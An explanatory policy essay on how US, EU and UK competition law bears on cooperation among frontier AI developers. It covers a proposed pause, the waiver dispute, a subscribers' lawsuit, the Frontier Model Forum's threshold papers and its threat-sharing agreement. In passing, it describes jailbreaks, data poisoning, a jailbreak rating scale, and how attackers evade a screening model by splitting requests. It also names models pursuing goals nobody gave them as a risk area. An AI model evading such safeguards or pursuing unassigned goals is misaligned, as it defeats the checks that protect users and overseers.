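Good motives offer limited protection under competition law. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by telling the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) infers from this that safety might not count in a pause's favour even under the rule of reason. He accepts that a court might treat a closely monitored pause more leniently, since the people most at risk from AI are often not the developers' customers.

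Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break it, even if it hopes others will follow. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it if the rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead thinks the resulting deal might count as an illegal limit on output.

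This requirement makes a prisoner's dilemma harder to escape. Developers in that position need to see what their rivals are doing and penalise whoever skips a safeguard. But a plaintiff would use any written commitments, verification and penalties to prove that an agreement existed. An assurance problem causes less legal trouble, because each company can announce its own plans and leave the others to decide on theirs.

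The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Sherman Act, but state attorneys general can also sue, and businesses and individuals bring most of the cases. A sympathetic administration in Washington could not prevent these suits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to 20 million people for six months, their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million.

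### Protections and their gaps

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, originally in 1984, for companies that feared lawsuits over joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so two developers that sign a contract to design safety tests together would very likely qualify. Informal calls between their safety teams might not, because for joint ventures the guarantee applies only to people making or carrying out a contract. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its products, and Felstead expects that exclusion to cover a joint pause.

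Warnings about attacks have separate antitrust protection. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, not prices, customers or business plans. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

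Neither document was written for AI models, so they fit AI threats imperfectly. A trick that lets an attacker take over an AI agent inside a company's network is an ordinary cyber threat. A trick that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen is just as worrying, but it threatens people, and the 2015 Act covers only threats to information systems. Sharing it is probably lawful under the rule of reason, though the companies would be relying on a comparison with cybersecurity.

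A developer with a specific plan can also ask the Justice Department for a business review. The Department replies that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even if it says it doesn't currently intend to sue, it can still sue later, and so can states and private plaintiffs. Felstead suggested in 2025 that developers had not requested a review because they feared that the Department would decline to answer and leave them more uncertain.

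Companies also used to have general guidelines. From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with a joint research project. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The comment period ended on 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for an explicit safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, proposed restoring the 20% limit and setting a 25% limit for research. Such limits would do little for the FMF's members, whose combined market share is far too large to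 qualify. The agencies have not yet issued new guidelines.

Felstead proposes several ways to fill the gaps. Congress could amend the 1984 research law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. It could also create an exemption for AI modelled on the 2015 one for cybersecurity. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The agencies could meanwhile write a safe harbour into new guidelines and encourage developers to request business reviews. The proposed information exemption looks the most useful, because it would protect companies from private lawsuits and cover dangers unrelated to computer networks. The amendment on pauses would be harder to draft, because Congress would have to define in advance which dangers justify holding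 back a product.

He also mentions Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This is probably the closest a president could come to granting a waiver without Congress.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), European enforcers can act without proving a formal agreement if they show that companies coordinated their conduct or exchanged information. A developer that tells a rival its release plans may therefore face enforcement in the EU even if neither company promises anything. However, the EU has a standing exemption for some joint research and development, and Felstead suggests that it might cover safety work.

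British law is similar to the EU's. In February 2026, the UK's competition authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. That case matters to any group of rivals that exchanges information through a third party, as the FMF's members do.

### Sorting six exchanges by risk

Suppose developers A and B are each about to release a new model and want to cooperate on safety. The table applies the American rules to six things they might exchange or agree on. The ratings are rough because courts have not yet ruled on such exchanges between AI developers.

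| What A and B share | Legal risk | Main reason | A safer way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak reports | Low | They resemble the threat data in the 2014 statement | Describe the attack and the fix, and leave out customers and plans |
| Test methods | Low | Joint research law covers this kind of work | Sign a contract, notify the agencies and publish the method |
| Capability thresholds | Low to moderate | A shared threshold can delay a competitor's product | Recommend a threshold and let each company decide what to do |
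| Unreleased test results | Moderate to high | They show how good the next product is | Give them to an independent tester who keeps them secret |
| Release dates | High | They are business plans, and rivals seldom need them for safety | Announce them to everyone or keep them private |
| A shared limit on training | Very high | It can look like an agreement to limit output | Act alone or ask for legislation |

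A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A report of one is easy to keep technical, but it is also easy to include commercial information by accident. If developer A writes that a jailbreak reported by developer B also works on A's next model, and adds that the model is due in March, A has disclosed a release date in an otherwise harmless report. Someone should therefore check each message before it goes out, even in an exchange that lawyers have approved.

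Capability thresholds carry more risk because the companies that set them also have to pass them. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a developer that helps set a threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model reaches the market. If two developers choose a test that needs a laboratory only they can afford, a smaller developer could fairly complain. The risk is lower if outsiders help write the test and anyone can use it.

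Sharing unreleased test results is risky because of what a rival can infer from them. A score on a test of hacking ability may be important safety information, but B can also use it to judge how strong A's next model is, and perhaps how soon A will release it. Sending the results through an intermediary doesn't necessarily reduce this risk. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casinos that had given private data on prices and occupancy to the same software provider, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court gave weight to the allegation that each casino knew its competitors were doing the same. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case against Las Vegas casinos in 2025. Although test scores are not prices, an intermediary that keeps each company's results from the others is safer than one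 that passes them on.

A shared limit on training is the riskiest of the six. A and B could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell both to stop if either model failed a test. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but A would still have to hold back its product if B's model failed.

### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged on 12 September that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least make them possible. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, officials would not have to join the talks, but he wanted them to grant a limited exemption for some safety discussions.

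Sam Altman supported the slowdown but disagreed about the law. He replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

Competition officials were unenthusiastic, for different reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was suspicious of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, a combination he said "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted by Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles). He worried that the largest developers would write rules that smaller ones couldn't meet. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law covers dangerous and defective products and has no exception for AI.

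Two other officials considered a waiver unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, agreed that the existing framework was sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also said the Department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The Department has not yet published an update.

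Kanter and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Kanter was defending work such as the exchange of threat information, which needs little extra protection. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate limits on the speed of progress, which Kanter's reassurance doesn't cover. Because "waiver" referred to both kinds of cooperation, officials could reject a waiver without saying much about either kind. The request also seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

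In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had already shown they couldn't be relied on. The Chamber, a business lobby, published a selection of answers without saying how many people replied, so the survey is useful for its arguments but doesn't reliably measure expert opinion.

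For a joint slowdown, the most important answer came from an expert who thought the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* might prevent courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition at all. If so, agency guidance could protect exchanges of technical information, which hardly reduce competition. It couldn't make a joint slowdown legally safe, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't overrule the Supreme Court.

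A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys it isn't conspiring with its rivals. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed federal legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own.

The White House has encouraged the companies to cooperate. In the accord of 29 September, six developers agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His support makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings less likely, but it doesn't by itself protect the companies from lawsuits by others.

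### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence they point to the essay and the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day. They also claim the coordination began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

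The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

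The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and courts have refused to treat similar behavior by competitors as a conspiracy on its own. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. In another case this year, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements with other companies had held back innovation in search, because they offered no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. AI subscribers may have similar difficulty showing which models they would have had without the alleged agreement. OpenAI canceled a release in September, but it cited its own test results as the reason.

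The case is at an early stage. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, noted in early October that the court had not certified a class, so the four subscribers could not yet sue on behalf of others. SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to private arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate it. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

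### Whether the law is what stops developers from sharing

Developers have complained about antitrust law for years. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers could work together on safety standards. Officials have also given them some reason for caution. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said he wanted to make sure AI companies didn't break the law through information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The subscribers' lawsuit makes their caution more reasonable, because even if the companies win, they will have paid lawyers to defend what their chief executives said in public.

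But the companies' behaviour suggests the law isn't the main obstacle to sharing technical safety information. Five days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Woodward said no developer had contacted his office about the issue. The companies did approach regulators in the following weeks, but a company that had long held back valuable safety information for legal reasons would probably have asked sooner.

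Developers also cooperate a good deal without a waiver. FMF members have exchanged threat information under contract since March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that year. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

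Competition law also doesn't explain well what developers seem to leave out. The FMF's agreement appears to cover threats but not ways of dealing with them, even though the 2014 statement expressly covered defensive measures. The law can't explain why a company leaves a safety paper unpublished either, since publishing doesn't require an agreement with anyone. Slow approval, fear of embarrassment and commercial advantage explain both better.

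Antitrust law probably discourages developers from sharing results on unreleased models, and it is a serious obstacle to any joint limit on development. A developer could find out how much the law hinders sharing defensive techniques by asking the Justice Department to review a plan to share them with its rivals. A favourable answer would remove much of the legal excuse for not sharing. If the answer were unfavourable, Congress would have a specific problem to fix.

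## Writing a common white paper

Competition law leaves rival developers fairly free to recommend a practice together, as long as each company decides for itself whether to follow it. The Frontier Model Forum has kept to such recommendations. It has published 25 papers since October 2023, and the four most relevant to how much danger is acceptable contain no numerical limit that all six members share.

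### How the FMF drafts a paper

The FMF interviewed its members' safety experts and held workshops with them for *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* draws on the safety frameworks that members had already published and on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the FMF's annual report, the regular meetings of biosafety experts informed three briefs, which covered how to classify biological tests, how widely to share the results, and where to set a threshold. Outside researchers in AI and biology also contributed to the brief on classifying tests.

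The FMF reviews papers before it publishes them. It promises "careful review" on its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page. On its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, it promises "rigorous expert review" because a paper on hacking could help attackers as well as defenders. Neither page identifies the reviewers or explains what would lead them to reject a draft.

The FMF publishes its papers under its own name and doesn't list individual authors. It doesn't disclose who writes the drafts, whether members vote on them, or whether one member can block a paper, and it publishes no dissents. When it reports a "preliminary consensus among member firms", readers can't tell whether six companies formally approved the text or six of their experts raised no objection.

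That difference matters in an assurance problem because a recommendation signed by a rival's head of security would be better evidence of the rival's intentions than a statement that unnamed experts agree. But anonymity probably makes the papers easier to write, since engineers can describe their employers' methods without having to defend them in public.

The FMF was a little more open with its newest paper, which sets out a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes named executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, three of whom sit on the FMF's board, but nobody from Meta. The FMF gave no reason for this, and Meta may have had objections or may just have been slow to supply a quote. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*,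 the rating method closely resembles one that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, though nobody has confirmed that the FMF worked from Anthropic's text.

The FMF also opened the rating method to public comment until 21 December 2026 and promised to consider the feedback with its members. It had invited comments on earlier technical reports by email, but its list of publications includes no replies to them. If it publishes the new comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, outsiders will get their first real view of how a paper changes between draft and final version.

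### What the 25 papers cover

The Frontier Model Forum has published 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, one research update and, in November 2026, the jailbreak paper. The table counts each paper once, under its main subject.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and assessment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
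| Cyber | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Security of AI systems | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | **8** | **9** | **25** |

Some papers could go in two rows. For example, the brief on testing models in several languages covers both weapons and hacking. The "other" row holds briefs on measuring training compute, handling incidents, and keeping a model's reasoning readable.

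The FMF has turned more of its attention to cyber and security, the subjects of four of its nine papers in 2026, compared with two of the 16 before that. The shift came late, after much of the rapid progress in hacking that the FMF's director later described to Congress. That progress happened between November 2024 and February 2026, when the FMF published no paper devoted to cyber risk, although its general reports covered the subject.

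The FMF has published less on other subjects. Its mandate covers chemical and radiological weapons, but it has no paper on either, and it has published only a research update on nuclear security. In 2025 it named autonomous behaviour, such as a model pursuing goals that nobody gave it, as one of three main areas of extreme risk. The brief on readable reasoning is the closest it has come to a paper on that subject. No title deals with how to train a model to behave well, with the release of models that anyone can download and modify, or with models that a company uses only internally.

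There is also no paper on slowing development, and the legal risk is enough to explain why. The law doesn't explain the other gaps, though papers on training methods may be missing because the methods are commercially valuable.

### Components and kinds of threshold

The FMF's papers on thresholds show most clearly how far its members can agree, because each one builds on the last. The first, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, came out in November 2024, when only a handful of companies had published a safety framework. According to the brief, a framework should identify the severe risks a developer's models could pose, set thresholds, explain how the developer will test whether a model has reached them, describe the safeguards it will then add, and state who makes sure the company follows the framework.

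The Frontier Model Forum's firmest recommendation is that developers commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" if a model crosses a threshold before they have effective safeguards. In a summary table in the same brief, the Forum calls more bluntly for a commitment to pause development or deployment. But it notes that every existing framework already included a commitment of this kind, so the recommendation required nothing new of the members that had published one.

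The wording is much softer elsewhere. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs six times in the main text. The brief recommends that firms "consider committing to sharing information" about their assessments publicly, again "as appropriate". A developer that considered this and decided to share nothing would have followed the recommendation.

The brief suggests, as examples, that a developer might reassess a model after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capability. Over a 64-fold increase, a developer that reassesses at every doubling would do so six times, while one that waits for each sixfold increase would do so twice. The FMF didn't choose between the figures. It also didn't define a unit of capability, so two developers could both promise to test at every doubling and still test at different times.

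Three months later came *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sets out four ways to draw the line:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training a model. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.
- A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm. Aviation regulators use this kind when they cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI developers lack the accident records to make such estimates.
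- A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen.
- An outcome threshold starts from a disaster and asks whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause it.

The FMF recommends using compute only as a first filter. It considers capability thresholds an effective compromise for now, since developers can measure capabilities more easily than risk, and expects risk thresholds to become more useful if risk estimates improve. The brief doesn't set a level for any of the four types of threshold. Most of it is explanation, and a developer could agree with all of it without changing its policy.

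The brief's inclusion of outcome thresholds suggests how the members reach agreement. The FMF cites Meta's description of its approach, which Meta published only four days before the brief. The other members mostly used capability thresholds. The brief accommodates both and calls outcome thresholds a promising compromise. There are good technical reasons to include them, but members also most easily approve a paper that finds merit in all of their methods.

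### Measuring risk against what rivals do

The Frontier Model Forum then turned to putting frameworks into practice. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, explains how developers gather evidence that a model has reached a threshold. Developers run structured tests and then have experts interpret the results. The tests vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide, so developers choose among them based on their resources and their plans for releasing the model. The Forum describes the report as a snapshot of current practices.

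A later paper in the series, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), gives four tests for whether a risk belongs in a safety framework. The model must add danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible way for it to happen, and the harm must come too fast or be too permanent for anyone to correct.

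The report also separates two decisions that the earlier papers had treated together. An "enabling capability threshold" marks the point at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to extreme harm. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to go ahead. A model can cross the enabling threshold and still be fit for release, so readers can't tell from a headline about the crossing whether the company broke its promise.

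The members came closest to agreeing on a number when defining severe harm. The FMF describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars and cites the British government's risk register, which defines an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. But the FMF adds that developers have no standard quantitative definition. The members' frameworks also overlap only partly in the dangers they cover, with each including at least two of three areas (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour).

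The members differ most over what to measure a new model against. A developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the level of danger in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. The second method allows what the FMF calls "risk creep". Suppose every developer considers a model acceptable if it raises the current chance of a major attack by no more than 10%. After seven releases that each raise it by 10%, the chance has almost doubled, although nobody has exceeded the limit. A developer using a fixed baseline and the same 10% limit would have objected to the second release.

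A fixed baseline has its own problem, because a developer that keeps to it may fall behind rivals that don't. As of June 2025, the members dealt with this in different ways:

- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for a model without safeguards. It could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.
- OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival had verifiably released a similar system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change.
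- Google warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them.
- Amazon, Meta and Microsoft counted what a model added to existing tools, so a rival's release could change their assessments without any special clause.

Google's clause is close to a written statement of the assurance problem. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to remain more careful than any rival that led them to relax their safeguards. That limits how far they can relax them, but a single careless developer, even one outside the FMF, could still lead both companies to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

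The Frontier Model Forum left the choice of baseline open. It offered one possible approach, in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to judge them. Sharing would help developers respond to what rivals actually do rather than to rumours. But a norm based on current practice can weaken as that practice weakens, so this approach doesn't remove the risk creep that the report describes.

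*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published at the end of the same month, covers the protective measures a developer can add to a model in the same three areas of danger, and how to assess them. In November 2024 the FMF had found no broad consensus on adding autonomous behaviour to the list. By June it said one was emerging. That is fairly quick for six competitors, although agreeing that a subject belongs in a framework is much easier than agreeing on a limit.

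### Six versions of a cyber threshold

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies the general scheme to cyber risks. After discussions among experts from its member companies, the FMF reported in February 2026 an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and the second if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help.

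The report prints the members' own thresholds side by side, as they stood in January 2026. This table paraphrases one from each company, though Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had several.

| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Term open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | "material" help |
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly" |
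| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "sufficient" help |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically | "best-practice" protection |
| Microsoft | Help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | "meaningful" help |
| OpenAI | Remove bottlenecks by automating attacks on protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws | "reasonably" protected |

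The consensus is loose. The members agree most clearly on the discovery of new software flaws, which five of the six, all but Google, include in at least one threshold. Only Microsoft's wording mentions low-skilled attackers, though Amazon's refers to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Meta's and OpenAI's thresholds include fully automated attacks, while Google's wording mentions neither novices nor automation.

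A model might help a computer science graduate find a valuable new flaw and automate an attack on it, but be unable to break into a company's network by itself. That model would very likely cross Amazon's threshold, but it would not cross the Meta threshold in the table. Whether it crossed Google's would depend on how much help counts as sufficient. The same model could therefore trigger stronger safeguards at one company and not at another, even if both followed their published policies.

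The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the ambiguity of "significant" leaves each developer to use its own judgement, which may make standards hard to compare. It suggests that the members agree on definitions of "significant" and of "state of the art" security. It also points out that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, such as government hacking groups, who may be able to do the most harm.

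The evidence varies at least as much as the wording. The FMF lists nine public tests that members have cited in their reports on models. Seven of these were cited by only one member each, and none by more than three. Even scores on the same test may not be comparable, because one developer may give its AI agent better hacking tools than another does. Three members had cited CyBench, but after Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score that spring, the test could no longer show whether one leading model was more dangerous than another.

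Outside researchers have tried to make such thresholds more exact. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events. In a simple example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 10% chance of choosing a certain target, then a 20% chance of finding a flaw, then a 50% chance of getting past the remaining defences, so the attack has a 1% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 40%, the chance of success doubles to 2%. The inputs would be uncertain, but developers could at least debate which of them are wrong and whether a doubling is significant.

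### Why the recommendations stay soft

A paper that needs everyone's approval tends to go only as far as the least willing member will accept. Suppose two of the six companies would agree to reassess their models after every doubling in capability, two after every fourfold increase and two only after a sixfold increase. The strictest rule that all six can accept is the sixfold one. They could instead list all three figures as examples, which would commit nobody. The 2024 brief gave its figures as examples in this way, but the FMF has never disclosed whether its members disagreed about them.

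The soft wording may have more innocent explanations. In 2024 nobody had good evidence that doubling was the right interval, and a false consensus on a number could have been harmful if governments had copied it. Lawyers may also have preferred it, given the legal risk of shared thresholds. The drafts would show which explanation mattered most, but the FMF doesn't publish them.

Many of the papers also provide lists rather than requirements. The cyber report lists five abilities that together may indicate a model has crossed a threshold, including writing complex malware and moving through a network after breaking in, but it doesn't specify how many of the five are enough. It also describes more than a dozen safeguards without prescribing a combination.

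Such lists are still useful to an engineer. The report explains, for instance, that a developer can quickly set up a second language model to screen users' requests, but this adds cost and delay, and attackers can evade it by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. A linear probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, is cheaper to run but usually needs retraining for each new model. A company with a small safety team could save weeks by starting from these comparisons. It could also adopt only the two cheapest measures and still truthfully announce that it uses safeguards the FMF describes.

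The most damaging omission is a record of which members follow the recommendations. The cyber report shows what each member's policy contained in January 2026, which is more than the earlier papers did, but it doesn't show whether the company applied that policy to a particular model. The FMF has a separate report on third-party assessments, and it could also publish a table of which members have adopted each recommendation, with a row for each recommendation and a column for each member. Members could leave a cell blank and explain why. The table would not require the companies to agree on anything new, so a refusal to publish it would also be informative.

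### The case for agreeing on words first

The FMF responds to complaints about soft wording by arguing that a young field needs a shared vocabulary before it can agree on limits. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says existing tests "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology", so the FMF treats a common understanding of them as a key first step.

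A limit on biological risk would mean little unless developers distinguished between kinds of tests. One developer might report that it tested a model for biological risk after giving it multiple-choice questions. Another might use the same words for a controlled study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only an internet search. The controlled study is much better evidence of what the model adds. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of December 2024 gives the two methods different names, and its appendix lists 18 public documents on biological testing, only six of which involved a controlled study. The brief also divides the creation of a biological threat into six steps, so that a developer that tests for help with one step doesn't appear to have tested for all of them.

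The argument was strong in 2024, but the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gave a reason to go further when it introduced its technical reports in April 2025. By then, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, half of them outside the FMF. Most of the frameworks shared the same broad structure but still varied considerably in practice, and the FMF argued that closer alignment would let people compare different companies' assurances. Ten months later, its members had agreed on the two cyber scenarios but had not defined "significant", and models were improving faster than the shared vocabulary.

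The jailbreak paper is a better sign. It gives developers a common scale for four questions: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The FMF plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This check can show that a definition has failed, but a phrase like "as appropriate" can't be tested this way. However, the scale rates attacks on safeguards and doesn't determine when a model is too dangerous to release. A sensible next step would be to test release thresholds in a similar way. The FMF could give the six members' experts the same test results for an imaginary model and publish how many of them thought it had crossed their company's cyber threshold.

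### A paper by named authors from several countries

Companies can also write common guidance outside their own association. On 9 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper on model specifications, or model specs, the documents in which developers describe how they intend their models to behave. A model spec might cover when a model should refuse a request, or whose instructions should come first when a user and a business customer want different things. The FMF has published nothing on model specs.

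*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) argues that little independent guidance exists for writing model specs, even though developers around the world have begun to publish them. The paper explains the benefits of having a spec, classifies what one can contain, and gives advice on writing one and putting it into practice. It also sets out eight open problems and makes recommendations to companies, governments, and research and civil society organisations.

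The paper names all 15 of its authors, who come from several countries. Readers can look up each author's expertise and employer, ask an author to defend a recommendation, and notice if one of them later takes a different view. They can't do this with an FMF brief. The authors also didn't need six competing companies to approve the text. Chinese developers, which aren't FMF members, may be more receptive to the paper because its authors are international.

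But Kembery and colleagues can't promise that any developer will follow their advice. FMF papers draw on staff who know what happens inside the largest American companies and can change it, so a rival can learn something about what those companies are willing to accept from even a weak recommendation. The two approaches could work together if independent authors proposed a definite rule under their own names and each developer then stated publicly whether it accepted the rule. People who are free to be specific would do the drafting, and no company could weaken the text for the others.

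## Sharing threats and incidents in confidence

White papers are public, so developers can't use them to warn one another about a weakness without also alerting attackers. Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on its rivals' models, and each company needs a week to block it. If A publishes the jailbreak at once, attackers have a week to use it against everyone. If A keeps it secret, A can fix its own model, but its rivals remain exposed until they find the problem themselves. If A tells only the other developers, they can all block the jailbreak before most attackers know about it.

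Other information is sensitive because publishing it could help attackers. A developer that catches a hacking group using its model will want rivals to look for the same group, but a public warning could show the group how the developer spotted it. If tests show that a new model can help with a difficult step in making a pathogen, other developers need to know what to test for, but a published account would reveal to terrorists which model to use.

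### The information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and incidents. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. It had also practised on already public material, alerting the relevant researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

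The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in a model. A jailbreak is one example. Another is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share technical signs that a particular hacking group is at work.
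- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A member might report that a model can help with a biological weapon or act autonomously in a dangerous way.

Only the six member companies take part. The Forum kept the scope narrow so it could connect the teams that fix these problems and spare them reports they can't use.

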